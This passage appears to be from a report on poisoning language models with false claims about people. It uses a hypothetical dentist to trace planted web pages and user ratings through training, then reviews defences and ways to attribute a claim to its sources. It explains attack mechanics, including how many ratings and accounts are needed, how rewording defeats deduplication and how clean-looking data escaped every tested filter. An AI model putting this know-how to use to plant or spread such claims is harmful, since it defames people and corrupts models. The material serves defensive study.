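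Later training can also change a model's behaviour without changing its statements. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning trading ships, which put certain rules ahead of profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the rules and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

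Replacing just 164 of those examples with ones that favoured profit cut the figure to 13 per cent, though the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. The experiment concerned motives, so it isn't direct evidence about a claim like Ellvig's conviction, but it shows that a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's decisions without much changing what it says.

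Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar problem with the tests of conviction from *Believe It or Not*. They used about 56,000 documents to teach a model that exploiting flaws in coding tests was acceptable because it helped developers find the flaws. The model passed adapted versions of the conviction tests, including a debate. They then rewarded it for cheating on coding problems. Such training can make models misbehave in other ways, and a prompt calling the cheating acceptable prevents this. The documents did not prevent it, and the model misbehaved more than a model that had not been trained on them.

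Other documents, which linked the same cheating to particular ethical views, did influence the model after the reward training. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more predictably than override an old one. A conviction would be a largely new association for someone as obscure as Ellvig, which is another reason to think that how well known she is affects how long the claim would last.

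### Clean text and corrections

If a company keeps training a model on pages that never mention Ellvig, the claim might fade. Chang and colleagues saw new facts fade between exposures, and Souly and colleagues found that backdoors slowly weakened under clean training. But false capitals did not fade when Tian and Rizoiu gave poisoned models 2,048 further updates on text that left out the affected countries. The number of answers beginning with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

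The amount of earlier training may explain the difference. Chang and colleagues trained their models on each invented fact up to ten times, whereas these models were trained three times on 1,000 false statements about each capital. A company can't assume that later training will remove a claim the model has learned thoroughly, though one it has barely learned may fade.

Training on true statements worked much better than training on fresh text about other subjects, which had left 11 of the 12 false answers in Llama 3.1 8B and all 12 in Gemma 2 9B. In one run with each model, true statements restored all 12 correct capitals when the models answered in a sentence. The false answers did not return after a further 512,000 tokens of unrelated text.

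A model can learn the corrected answer and still make bad decisions. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced every true statement about the chosen capitals with a false one, then later trained the models on the true statements. The models then preferred the right capital in at least 96 per cent of direct tests, but won only 10.8 per cent of rounds in the guessing game, where random choice would win 12.5 per cent. Clean models that received the same correction won 88.4 per cent.

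The correction itself seems to have broken an ability that still worked, because the poisoned models had won 81 to 94 per cent of rounds before it. The paper says that correction restored the fact but not the decisions built on it, which wrongly suggests that the poison had already ruined those decisions. The corrected models weren't acting on the falsehood either, since they picked the false capital in only 25 of 825 rounds. Their yes-or-no answers had become almost random.

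The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, which is closer to what happens on the web. In that case, correction restored the right answer in nearly every direct test, and the models' success rate in the game fell only from 88.8 to 82.7 per cent. Both results come from three runs of one small model, so they don't show that corrections usually do harm, but they are a reason to test corrected models on practical tasks.

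In the experiments by Churina and colleagues, answers often stayed stable for a long stretch of training and then flipped suddenly. A company that tested a model partway through an update could therefore find the right answer and miss a later change.

Copying part of a clean model's internal activity into the poisoned one restored the right answer in up to 56.8 per cent of cases. But the clean model supplied the missing information, so this doesn't show that the poisoned model still had the right answer stored.

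### When an accusation outlives its details

In the bushfire experiment, more than half of the poisoned models' answers that asserted arson arrests did not include the posts' figure of 183. Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the legal wording separately to find out what led the models to learn the accusation. Each row of the table covers 12 answers.

| Number of people in the passages | Legal wording | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
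|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (correct) | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0 | 0 |
| 24 (correct) | Arrested for arson | 7 | 0 |
| 183 (inflated) | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0 | 5 |
| 183 (inflated) | Arrested for arson | 8 | 5 |

The models learned the accusation from the wording, even when the number beside it was correct. They could also learn the inflated number without the accusation.

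As training continued, the models gave the planted number less often, but its effect on decisions persisted. When asked how many people police had charged, the models trained on the false posts gave 183 in 22 of 48 replies at an early checkpoint and in 3 at the end. Many of the final replies gave 133 instead, also far above the true figure of 24. Tian and Rizoiu checked each reply against limits of 50 and 100 people, and the number of wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Neutral training still ended with 68 wrong results, so the posts caused only some of these errors.

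A false accusation usually harms a person more than its details do. Suppose the planted pages about Ellvig name a court, a year and a sentence. Later training might remove all three from a model's answers to patients but leave the claim that she has a fraud conviction. The vaguer claim would be harder to disprove, because patients who knew the court and year could check its records, but without those details they wouldn't know where to look. A company that searched its model's answers for the false court or year could also wrongly conclude that the claim was gone.

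The page making the accusation could include accurate details. If Ellvig had been a witness in a fraud trial, her enemy could name the right court and date but call her the defendant. A correction would need to say that she was a witness, because confirming the date would leave the accusation in place.

Accurate information in the prompt can keep a model from repeating a falsehood it has learned. When Tian and Rizoiu added an explanation of the legal categories to the question, none of the poisoned models' 12 answers asserted arson arrests. A chatbot that retrieved a reliable page about Ellvig might leave out the conviction, but it could repeat the claim when its search found nothing.

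### When a new model replaces the old one

A new model trained from scratch starts with random parameters, so it has to learn the claim again from text. If the company reuses the same training set, the new model will probably learn the claim, provided there are plenty of planted pages. The 250 gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues used, for example, worked in models trained from several random starting points.

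Refreshed data makes the outcome less certain. If new filters removed half of 250 planted pages, the remaining 125 would be close to the 100 that failed in those gibberish experiments. But the dataset could also gain copies of the accusation, including chatbot answers that people had posted online. Companies train models on text that other models wrote, so an old model could pass the claim on if it repeated it there.

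A product with a new name may use an older pretrained model that the company has post-trained again, and it can inherit what that model learned. Nutter and colleagues trained a pretrained OLMo 3 model on documents, then added the resulting parameter changes to later versions of the same model. The documents still influenced versions that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. A false claim learned by a shared pretrained model could likewise appear in several chatbots, including ones released long after the original pages had gone.

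Deleting those pages doesn't necessarily keep them out of the next pretraining run either. FineWeb, for example, includes web pages collected as far back as 2013, so a developer could train a new model on an old copy of the accusation years after Ellvig got it removed from the website.

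## Filtering ratings and conversations before training

Once a model has learned a false claim about Mara Ellvig, later training may not remove it, so it is easier to stop the claim before training. A company can do this more easily with conversations and ratings than with web pages, because it knows which account sent each one. In the ratings attack described earlier, Hillel and colleagues put their poisoned ratings into the training set without any filtering. They say they could not evaluate any private safeguards in commercial systems.

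### Account checks and caps

Before collecting ratings, a company can require a login or phone number, set a CAPTCHA (a test that is hard for software to pass) and limit how often one account can rate answers. These checks stop simple bots and take honest users a little time, but they barely affect an attacker who rates answers by hand.

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, worked out how such checks raise the price of an attack. They studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one, which determines a public ranking. Leaving out a one-off cost that applies only to that site, their formula is:

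cost = ⌈*N*/*m*⌉ × (cost of an account) + *N* × (cost of an action)

*N* is the number of votes or ratings the attack needs, *m* is the most one account can contribute, and the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose that planting the claim about Ellvig takes 500 poisoned ratings, and that the company uses at most five ratings from each account in one training round. Her enemy then needs 500 / 5 = 100 accounts, while one would be enough without the cap. If the company detects half of those accounts and discards their ratings, only 250 ratings get through, and her enemy needs 200 accounts to reach 500. In general, if the attack takes *N* ratings, and the company uses at most *m* from each account and detects a share *d* of the accounts, the attacker needs *N* / (*m*(1 − *d*)) accounts.

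| Share of accounts detected | Ratings left from 100 accounts | Accounts needed for 500 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 100 |
| 50% | 250 | 200 |
| 80% | 100 | 500 |
| 90% | 50 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 25 | 2,000 |

Good detection is far more useful than mediocre detection. Raising the detection rate from zero to 50 per cent adds 100 accounts to the number an attacker needs, while raising it from 90 to 95 per cent adds 1,000.

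The example assumes that the company catches each account independently. One person's accounts may share a phone number or payment card, or may have signed up on the same afternoon, so finding half of them could expose the rest. But the threshold of 500 is invented, and 250 ratings might still have some effect. The cap also applies to each round separately, so if the company keeps old ratings, the 50 undetected accounts could add another 250 in the next round.

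The cap has to be a fixed number of ratings, because a percentage gives little protection in a large dataset. A rule that no user may supply more than 0.1 per cent of a million ratings would let one user contribute 1,000. The ratings experiments suggest that the other 999,000 would do little to dilute them.

A cap on each subject would be stricter. If the company used only one rating per account about any named person, her enemy would need 500 accounts instead of 100. This would discard few honest ratings, since few people have reason to rate five answers about the same dentist. A general cap discards more of them, including most ratings from people who rate answers often and carefully. A company with millions of users would probably still have enough ratings, but a small one might not.

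### Removing names and personal details

The company can next replace names in the conversations with a neutral marker such as PERSON, so the rated answer states that a court convicted PERSON of fraud. Training on that answer might make the model slightly more likely to write about fraud convictions, but would not link Ellvig to one. The company can do this without deciding whether the accusation is true or whether the user meant harm. Replacing names would block most planted claims about private individuals.

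Companies describe such removal only briefly. Microsoft says that it removes names, phone numbers, addresses and account identifiers from Copilot conversations before training. It describes this as removing information that could identify the user, so it is unclear whether the names of other people the user discusses, such as a dentist, are also removed. Anthropic mentions automated tools that filter or obscure sensitive data, and OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. These descriptions don't include error rates.

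An average error rate would be a poor guide to a targeted attack anyway, because software tends to repeat its mistakes. If a tool found 95 per cent of names and its misses were random, it would leave Ellvig's name in about 25 of the 500 poisoned ratings. But a tool that recognises "Mara Ellvig" once will probably recognise the name nearly every time, while one that mistakes "Ellvig" for the name of a business could miss it in all 500.

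Public figures are harder to protect by removing names. Removing every name would spoil conversations about history, politics and novels, so a company may exempt well-known people. Even without an exemption, a false claim could refer to "the prime minister of Armenia" without naming him, and a model that already connects the office with the man could apply the claim to him.

An indirect description, such as "the dentist beside the railway station" in a named town, could also get a claim about Ellvig past the filter, but it would help her enemy much less. Unless the model already linked that description to her name, it would probably not repeat the accusation to a patient who asked about her by name, though it might to one who asked about the dentist beside the station.

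Removing names can also interfere with later checks. If a hundred accounts praise answers about Ellvig's conviction, her name connects the conversations, and replacing it with PERSON makes them look unrelated. A company can avoid this by counting names before it removes them, or by giving each name its own code until the checks are done.

### Duplicates

When many accounts rate the same prompt and answer, they produce obvious copies. Deduplication keeps one copy of each, so it would reduce 500 identical ratings to one. But honest users also ask identical questions, and deduplication would discard the number who liked an answer, which is useful information. Merging the copies into one example with a capped count would preserve some of that information.

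An attacker can get past exact deduplication by varying the wording, and this doesn't seem to weaken the attack. Hillel and colleagues found that a mixture of prompt versions worked about as well as a single version in forced-choice tests, and about 2.5 per cent better in open-ended tests.

Rejecting repeated prompts would be more of an obstacle on Chatbot Arena, where voters don't know which models they are comparing. An attacker there has to train software to recognise each model's answers, and Huang and colleagues estimated that a new prompt would add about $2.20 to the cost. Ellvig's enemy already knows which chatbot is answering and can reword a question for free. Software that groups texts by meaning would catch more rewording, but it might also group complaints from patients who had independently had the same bad experience.

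### Finding accounts that work together

Chatbot Arena is the best-documented example of this problem, although the attacks on it were simulated. The site told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no real attempt to manipulate its ranking. The researchers used records of about 1.7 million votes to estimate that moving a leading model by one to four places would take about 160 to 3,800 dishonest votes. For models near the bottom of the ranking, which had received fewer honest votes, 126 to 574 were enough.

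*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a more efficient method. The site calculates all its scores together, so a vote between two other models can help the model the attacker is promoting. With this method, hundreds of votes could improve a model's rank.

They also tested three countermeasures:

- Suspending users who cast the same vote 100 times in a row removed about 80 per cent of the gain from a simple attack that abstained whenever the favourite was absent.
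- Comparing each user's votes with normal voting patterns caught several strategies. But when the attacker cast about a fifth of the votes normally, detection fell to 20 per cent, while the attacker lost less than 15 per cent of the gain.
- Discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results reduced the attacker's gain from ten places at the loosest setting to six at the strictest.

Discarding surprising votes removes some that are honest and correct. This would make a model's recent improvement harder to detect.

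Huang and colleagues compare each user's votes with normal voting. Their method calculates how probable the votes would be for a typical honest voter, then flags the user if fewer than 1 per cent of simulated honest voters look as unusual. In a product with a million raters, that threshold would flag about 10,000 honest people. Even if it also caught all 100 of the attacker's accounts, only about 1 per cent of the flagged accounts would be malicious. Banning every flagged account would be indefensible, but the company could leave them all out of training and lose only about 1 per cent of its raters.

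Chatbot Arena has used several of these defences. When the research began, it had bot protection, rate limits and a check for malicious users, and was adding logins and another CAPTCHA. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) reports that the site also monitors users' queries for patterns that suggest coordinated voting. The site, now called Arena, lists a model only after its rating has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes (Arena, 2026).

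A chatbot company could set a similar minimum by ignoring ratings of answers about a named person until enough apparently unrelated accounts had rated such answers. Few honest users rate answers about Ellvig, so a sudden group of 100 accounts would stand out if the company counted ratings for each named person. The same group would go unnoticed among the ratings of answers about a president. Although Ellvig's obscurity makes her easier to attack, it also makes an attack easier to detect with these counts.

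### What the troll study found

Before ChatGPT existed, researchers at Meta studied how a chatbot could learn from the public when some users were trying to mislead it. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained small classifiers to separate safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from simulated honest users and trolls. Each training set had only 200 messages, about ten per user, and half came from trolls. In the main test, the trolls reversed 80 per cent of their labels.

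To find suspicious labels, the team divided the data into parts, trained a model on all but one, and used it to predict the labels in the remaining part. The team then removed messages whose labels disagreed with the predictions, all data from users with too many disagreements, or both. The table gives error rates on clean test data.

| Method | Honest users only | Trolls who reverse labels | "Gaslight" trolls |
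|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove every bad label (ideal case) | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Judging users and messages together worked best against ordinary trolls, because someone who mislabels one message has usually mislabelled others. But only 54 per cent of the messages this method removed had bad labels, so it also discarded many correctly labelled ones. When every user was honest, filtering raised the error rate from 4 to 5 per cent.

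The team also tried a softer score, which combined the reliability of a message with the average reliability of the same user's other messages. They tested it on conversations from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta had released to the public. Paid reviewers judged 31 per cent of users' messages in these conversations to be poor quality. The combined score identified bad messages better than a method that scored each message on its own.

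The "gaslight" trolls are the closest match to Ellvig's enemy. They submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise, and labelled them all safe. All three filters in the table made the error rate worse against these trolls. Ju and colleagues suggest that part of the difficulty was that the training data had no correctly labelled examples of such messages. Ratings about Ellvig's supposed conviction could have the same problem. If nobody else has rated an answer about it, the company's model has no basis for predicting the right rating or flagging the false one.

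In one puzzling gaslight result, removing whole users eliminated 63 per cent of the trolls' messages and no honest ones, yet the error rate rose from 21 to 38 per cent. The training sets were small, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The conclusion that a user's other ratings help identify a bad one is more secure, because it held in several settings and on real conversations.

### Checking statements about people

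A company can also filter answers by what they claim. Software could pick out answers that accuse a named person of a crime, then pass them to a reviewer or to a model that searches for evidence. This is the first filter in the sequence that checks whether the accusation is true, and it would remove claims that contradict the record.

Checking accusations with a search is expensive, and it works worst for people like Ellvig, because the search might find nothing about her record, or only pages that her enemy had published. A cheaper rule would exclude every accusation against a private individual, true or false. The company would lose some true statements, but it has little reason to train a chatbot on what users say about private people's criminal convictions.

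The company could replace a suspect answer instead of deleting it. Cheruvu and colleagues did this with toxic language. They replaced the replies that a classifier flagged as toxic with harmless ones, fine-tuned a chatbot on the result, then used DPO to make it prefer the replacements to the originals. This reduced toxicity even when the classifier had become up to 85 per cent worse at finding one kind of toxic message, because the chatbot applied what it had learned to messages that the classifier missed.

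For Ellvig, the replacement might be a reply that there is no reliable information about a conviction. Training on many such pairs could teach a model to be careful about accusations in general, including those the filter missed. But Cheruvu and colleagues did not test factual claims, and caution about accusations may be harder to learn than avoiding insults.

### Ratings of claims that the user supplied

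In the ratings attack, the user writes the false statement in the prompt and the model repeats it. A thumbs-up on such an answer shows that the user liked a sentence they had provided, which is weak evidence of the quality of the model's knowledge. The company could therefore also give less weight to ratings of answers that repeat a claim from the prompt. At a tenth of the normal weight, the attack would need 5,000 ratings instead of the 500 in the earlier example, and 1,000 accounts instead of 100. This is an inference from how the attack works, and Hillel and colleagues did not test it.

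The filter cannot distinguish a planted lie from an honest correction. Suppose the chatbot has confused Ellvig with Maria Ellving, who did go to prison. A patient points out the mistake, the chatbot repeats the corrected version, and the patient gives it a thumbs-up. The true statement also came from the prompt, so the filter would discount it just as it would a lie. Ellvig would lose one of the few ways people who know her could improve the model's answers.

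A blanket rule would also discard useful ratings of summaries and translations, which should repeat what the user supplied. It seems reasonable to apply the discount only to factual statements about people, and to send corrections to a reviewer instead of training on them. That would treat her friends and her enemy alike until someone had checked the facts. An attacker might still avoid the discount if the chatbot took the accusation from a retrieved web page, so the filter would also have to compare the answer with retrieved text.

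### Training that tolerates wrong labels

Some poisoned ratings will pass every filter, so researchers have also tried to make preference tuning less sensitive to them. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) divides existing methods into those that assume a particular pattern of errors, which may be unrealistic, and those that are designed for the worst plausible data, which can make them too conservative.

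A simple method of the first kind, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, assumes that each label has the same chance ε of being wrong. It replaces the DPO loss with:

L = [(1 − ε)*A* − ε*B*] / (1 − 2ε)

*A* is the ordinary loss for the recorded preference, and *B* is the loss with the two answers swapped. Call the loss for the true preference *T* and the loss for the reversed one *F*. The label is right with probability 1 − ε, in which case *A* = *T* and *B* = *F*. It is wrong with probability ε, in which case *A* = *F* and *B* = *T*. When the formula is averaged over both cases, the *F* terms cancel and leave [(1 − ε)² − ε²]*T* / (1 − 2ε), which equals *T*, so the labeling errors cancel out over many pairs. At ε = 0.5, the labels are no better than random guesses and the formula divides by zero.

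This fails against a targeted attack. Perhaps 10 per cent of all labels are wrong, but every label on the pairs about Ellvig's conviction might be. With ε = 0.1, the formula multiplies the initial push from every recorded preference by 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25, including the push towards the false claim. Honest pairs receive the same increase, but if none of them concern Ellvig, they do not offset the stronger push towards the claim.

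*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) presents a newer method that concentrates its corrections on labels that seem unreliable. The experiment used 19,852 pairs and a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the labels reversed, the model trained with the new method won 53.4, 53.7 and 55.1 per cent of comparisons against a model trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels. That is impressive for accidental errors, but the experimenters reversed labels at random, whereas an attacker would choose which ones to reverse.

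*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers deliberately reversed preference labels. Its method calculates how much training would change if each label were reversed, then removes the *K* pairs with the largest possible effect, where *K* is the most reversals the company expects. A gentler version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. Neither version tries to work out which labels are false.

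They tested it on 160,000 pairs with 30 per cent of the labels reversed, which they call a severe stress test. They measured the model's distance from one trained on clean data, with zero meaning identical. When the attacker had chosen the most influential pairs, removing them cut this distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack that steered the model towards a chosen result, the best version reached 0.118, compared with 0.130 for a similar method without the removal. With fewer reversals, the loss of good data could outweigh the benefit. The company also has to guess *K*. If it guesses too low, the mathematical guarantee no longer holds, and if too high, it discards more good data.

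The main results apply to a much simpler kind of model than a chatbot, and in them the attacker reverses existing labels instead of adding new pairs. The method may also work poorly in Ellvig's case. A pair has a large possible effect when its two answers are very different by the model's measure. "A court convicted Mara Ellvig of fraud" and "No court convicted Mara Ellvig of fraud" differ by one word, so the method might well keep that pair.

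### When poisoned data looks clean

All the filters that read the data depend on poisoned examples containing something to find. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) show in *Phantom Transfer* that poisoned examples can lack any such sign. They told one model to favour a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, while writing short, ordinary answers to general questions. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or seemed to praise it. Other models, including some from a different company, still came to favour the subject after being fine-tuned on the remaining answers.

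None of the 11 defences tested reliably stopped this attack. One defence used a model that was given exact details of how the attack worked and which subject it promoted, but it flagged at most 5.8 per cent of the poisoned answers. Having another model paraphrase every answer weakened the effect in many cases but did not remove it. The basic versions of the filters caught every example of an ordinary backdoor with a visible trigger, so the failure was not simply due to bad filters.

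This is strong evidence that clean-looking data can change a model's attitude, but planting a claim is different. An attitude can affect many small choices of wording, whereas it is hard to see how harmless answers about other subjects could convey that a court convicted one dentist. The attacker also had to control how the answers were written, which a user who only rates the answers of a company's own model can't do. The attack's success depended on the share of poisoned answers rather than their number, and most of the training sets were entirely poisoned. On this evidence, a company should worry more about a group that wants a model to dislike a politician than about Ellvig's enemy.

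### Testing the new model

The company's last chance to catch a planted claim before release is to question the trained model. In the *Phantom Transfer* study, a judge used direct questions, such as what the model liked best, and suspected every model poisoned with a simple attack, but it also suspected the unpoisoned model 30 per cent of the time. An automated auditing tool barely distinguished the poisoned models from the unpoisoned one. Direct questions worked much less well when the attack included a trigger, but a planted claim has to appear without one.

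General benchmarks would miss the claim, so a company could instead collect the names that appear beside accusations in its ratings, before any removal step, and ask the new model about each one with web search off. It would need to ask more than once. If the model repeats the claim in a share *p* of its answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a claim appears in 5 per cent of answers, asking 20 times would find it about 64 per cent of the time, and asking 60 times would find it about 95 per cent of the time. Asking 60 times about each of 100,000 names would require six million answers and a way to check them. Comparing the results with the previous model's would help to separate newly learned accusations from ones the model tends to invent.

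A company can learn from a failed test that something is wrong, but not which ratings caused it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of what data a company used and where it came from, along with filters for poisoned content. They judge that both remain "significantly underdeveloped". Without the records, a company that found the claim about Ellvig could block the answer, but it would struggle to remove the ratings behind it before the next round of training.

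## Finding out what entered training

Suppose a chatbot with web search switched off tells a patient that a court convicted the dentist Mara Ellvig of fraud. An auditor would want to know whether the training data contained the accusation and, if so, who put it there. The answers could matter in court, for example in the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over false statements from its AI. The developer can search its own data and logs. An outsider, such as Ellvig's lawyer or a journalist, usually has only the finished model and has to infer what it was trained on from its behaviour.

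### Searching the training data

The developer can start by searching the training data for Mara Ellvig's name. Reading trillions of tokens for every query would take too long, so search tools build an index beforehand. Infini-gram, a tool from 2024, uses a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the text, sorted by the text that starts there. This sorting puts all occurrences of her name next to each other in the list. To find them, the software checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the name, and repeats. This takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens.

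The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for searching it. The tool finds the longest stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the stretches with the rarest wording and shows up to ten documents for each. For one OLMo model, it searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data. An average answer takes about 4.5 seconds on a server without AI chips, but the index files need 40 terabytes of fast disks. Users can see the original web address for most pretraining documents.

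In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) shrank the index to 44 per cent of the text's size. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine, and estimate that all of Common Crawl, about 1,000 terabytes, would take 1,200 machine-days. Their public search page covers two open training sets and three Common Crawl releases from early 2025. Ellvig's lawyer could use a page like this to check whether the accusation had reached an archive that many developers use, though a match wouldn't show that a particular company had trained on it.

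Exact matching fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method at ranking the true source, because every new name interrupted the match. A developer that paraphrases web pages before training has the same problem. The attacker's exact sentences may not survive paraphrasing, although Graf and colleagues found that planted claims often do. Searching for Ellvig's name avoids much of this problem, since a paraphrase would probably keep the name. The developer should also search for "Dr Ellvig", common misspellings and descriptions such as "the dentist beside the railway station".

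If a thorough search finds no training document linking Ellvig to a crime, the model probably invented the conviction or confused her with somebody else. Finding such documents is less conclusive, because the model might have invented the conviction without them. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes.

### Tracing a document to its author

To find out who planted the claim, the developer needs records that link each training example to its origin. For a web page, these would include the address, the date of the crawl and a link from any rewritten version back to the original. For a conversation, they would include the account, the date and which words the user typed. A rating needs its own record of which account gave it, because the model wrote the text being rated. Without that record, the developer could find an answer that mentions Ellvig's conviction but not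 know which account approved it.

Good records can also reveal accounts that worked together, but they trace a claim only as far as an account or a website. If the accusation was in a comment under a news story, only the news site might know who posted it.

Banerjee and Aarne also recommend tamper-proof logging. This would matter if the suspect worked for the developer, since someone who can change the training data might also be able to change the record of where it came from.

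### Estimating which documents mattered

Suppose the search finds 250 pages that accuse Ellvig and 40 that don't. *Training data attribution* tries to estimate which of them caused the answer. The best-known method, *influence functions*, estimates how the model would change if the developer left out one document and trained it again:

I(*z*, *q*) = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

- *z* is a training document and *q* is the question with the model's answer.
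- L is the training penalty, −ln *p*, added up or averaged over the tokens.
- ∇L is the gradient, a list showing how the penalty would change if each parameter increased slightly.
- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training penalty curves around the finished model. Its inverse, H⁻¹, gives less weight to changes that the rest of the training data would strongly resist.

A high score means leaving out the document should make the answer less likely. In a toy model with two parameters, the gradient for the fraud answer might be (2, −1). If we ignore H, a page making the accusation, with gradient (3, −1), scores 2 × 3 + (−1) × (−1) = 7. A page about opening hours, with gradient (1, 2), scores 2 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 0.

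The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the penalty, but large models rarely reach one. It also estimates the effect of one document at a time. If 250 pages make the same accusation, leaving out any one of them might change almost nothing, even if together they are the whole cause. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note both problems in *Under the Influence*.

The size of gradients is another obstacle. A gradient has one number for every parameter, so a single document's gradient can run to billions of numbers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, ran several attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four high-end chips, but each run scored only 512 passages of 512 tokens. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, covered a whole training set of 160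 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model. Their method, TrackStar, compressed each gradient to about 65,000 numbers, and the index still took up 87 terabytes. OLMo's training set is nearly 30 times larger than the one they covered.

In a test on 5,415 facts, TrackStar's ten highest-ranked passages included one that stated the fact in 51.5 per cent of cases, compared with 84.5 per cent for BM25, an ordinary keyword search. But when the model was trained for one more step on the retrieved passages, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer about two and a half times as much as BM25's did. A passage that states a fact isn't always the one that most affects the model's answer.

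Some of the influential passages show how models guess. The model correctly answered that a man called Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top-ranked passage was about a professor also called Alemayehu. If the highest-ranked documents for Ellvig were about other women called Mara, or other dentists with convictions, the model more likely guessed or confused two people than learned a planted claim.

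Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions more strictly by training small models with and without the sentences that supported particular facts. At best, 35 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as a city and its country. The researchers warn that mistakes could lead to "unwarranted blame", which is a serious risk if an auditor uses the scores to decide which website or account planted the claim about Ellvig.

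Tracing a claim to its training documents is even harder when many documents repeat it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents the model had learned each one from. A method called TRAK found about 90 per cent of the right documents when each fact had one document, but fewer than 10 per cent when each had 50 differently worded documents. Adding unrelated documents that resembled the test question reduced that share to almost zero.

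Part of the reason is the factor 1 − *p*, which also limits how much a model learns from a token it can already predict. Once the model has learned the accusation well, the word "fraud" produces almost no gradient, and the gradient from the rest of the page outweighs it. Yu and colleagues replaced the penalty with −ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], which removes this factor, and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Together, these changes raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

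Keyword search did well throughout the tests because the invented facts contained distinctive names. "Ellvig" is distinctive too, so a developer would probably do best to search for the name and use influence scores only to rank the results.

### Training again without the suspect documents

The most direct test is to remove the suspect documents, train the model again and ask it the same questions. Repeating a large model's pretraining is extremely expensive, but the developer could restart from a copy saved before the model reached those documents, if it kept one. If the suspect examples are ratings, the developer need only repeat the preference tuning. Training runs vary by chance, so the developer should train several times with the suspect data and several times without it.

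Retraining results need careful interpretation. Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia-trained model had learned roughly 660 of the facts they examined. When they removed the supporting sentences and trained again, the new model got only 261 of these wrong. It was choosing from a list of answers, so it may have guessed some of the correct ones or worked them out from related text. Similarly, a retrained model might still accuse Ellvig because it guessed, or because the developer missed some copies. If the accusation disappeared in every repeated run, that would be strong evidence that the documents had caused it.

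A newer method estimates the result without training again. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate how the finished model's answer would respond to a small change in the weight of each training example. If *g*ᵢ is that response for example *i*, then:

change in the answer's score ≈ −(sum of *g*ᵢ over the removed examples)

They report that these predictions are nearly exact. One calculation covers every possible set of removed documents, so the developer could estimate the combined effect of all 250 pages. But *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that the calculation has to work back through the entire training procedure. Each new question also needs its own calculation. An auditor interested only in Ellvig would have few questions, so the remaining difficulty is the size of the training run.

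### Testing for a document from outside

An outsider can try *membership inference*, which tests from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The basic test uses the average log-probability the model gives to the text's *n* tokens:

*s*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(token | everything before it)

If *s*(*x*) is above a chosen threshold, the tester concludes that the model trained on the text. The test can't be used on products that show their answers without the probabilities behind them. Predictable writing also scores highly whether or not the model trained on it. A stronger test subtracts the score that a *reference model* gives the same text, ideally a model trained on the same data without that text.

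Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, gave this test nearly ideal conditions. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, inserting one randomly chosen document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. Their reference was the Allen Institute's original run, which used the same data in the same order apart from the insertions and was therefore a better reference than any outsider would have.

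Training a model once on a new document made each of the document's tokens about 2 per cent more likely on average. A test based on this difference ranked a training document above one outside the training data 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of documents outside the training data, the test caught only 3.8 per cent of the training documents. If an auditor tested 10,000 pages, 100 of which were in the training data, the test would correctly flag about 4 pages and wrongly flag 99.

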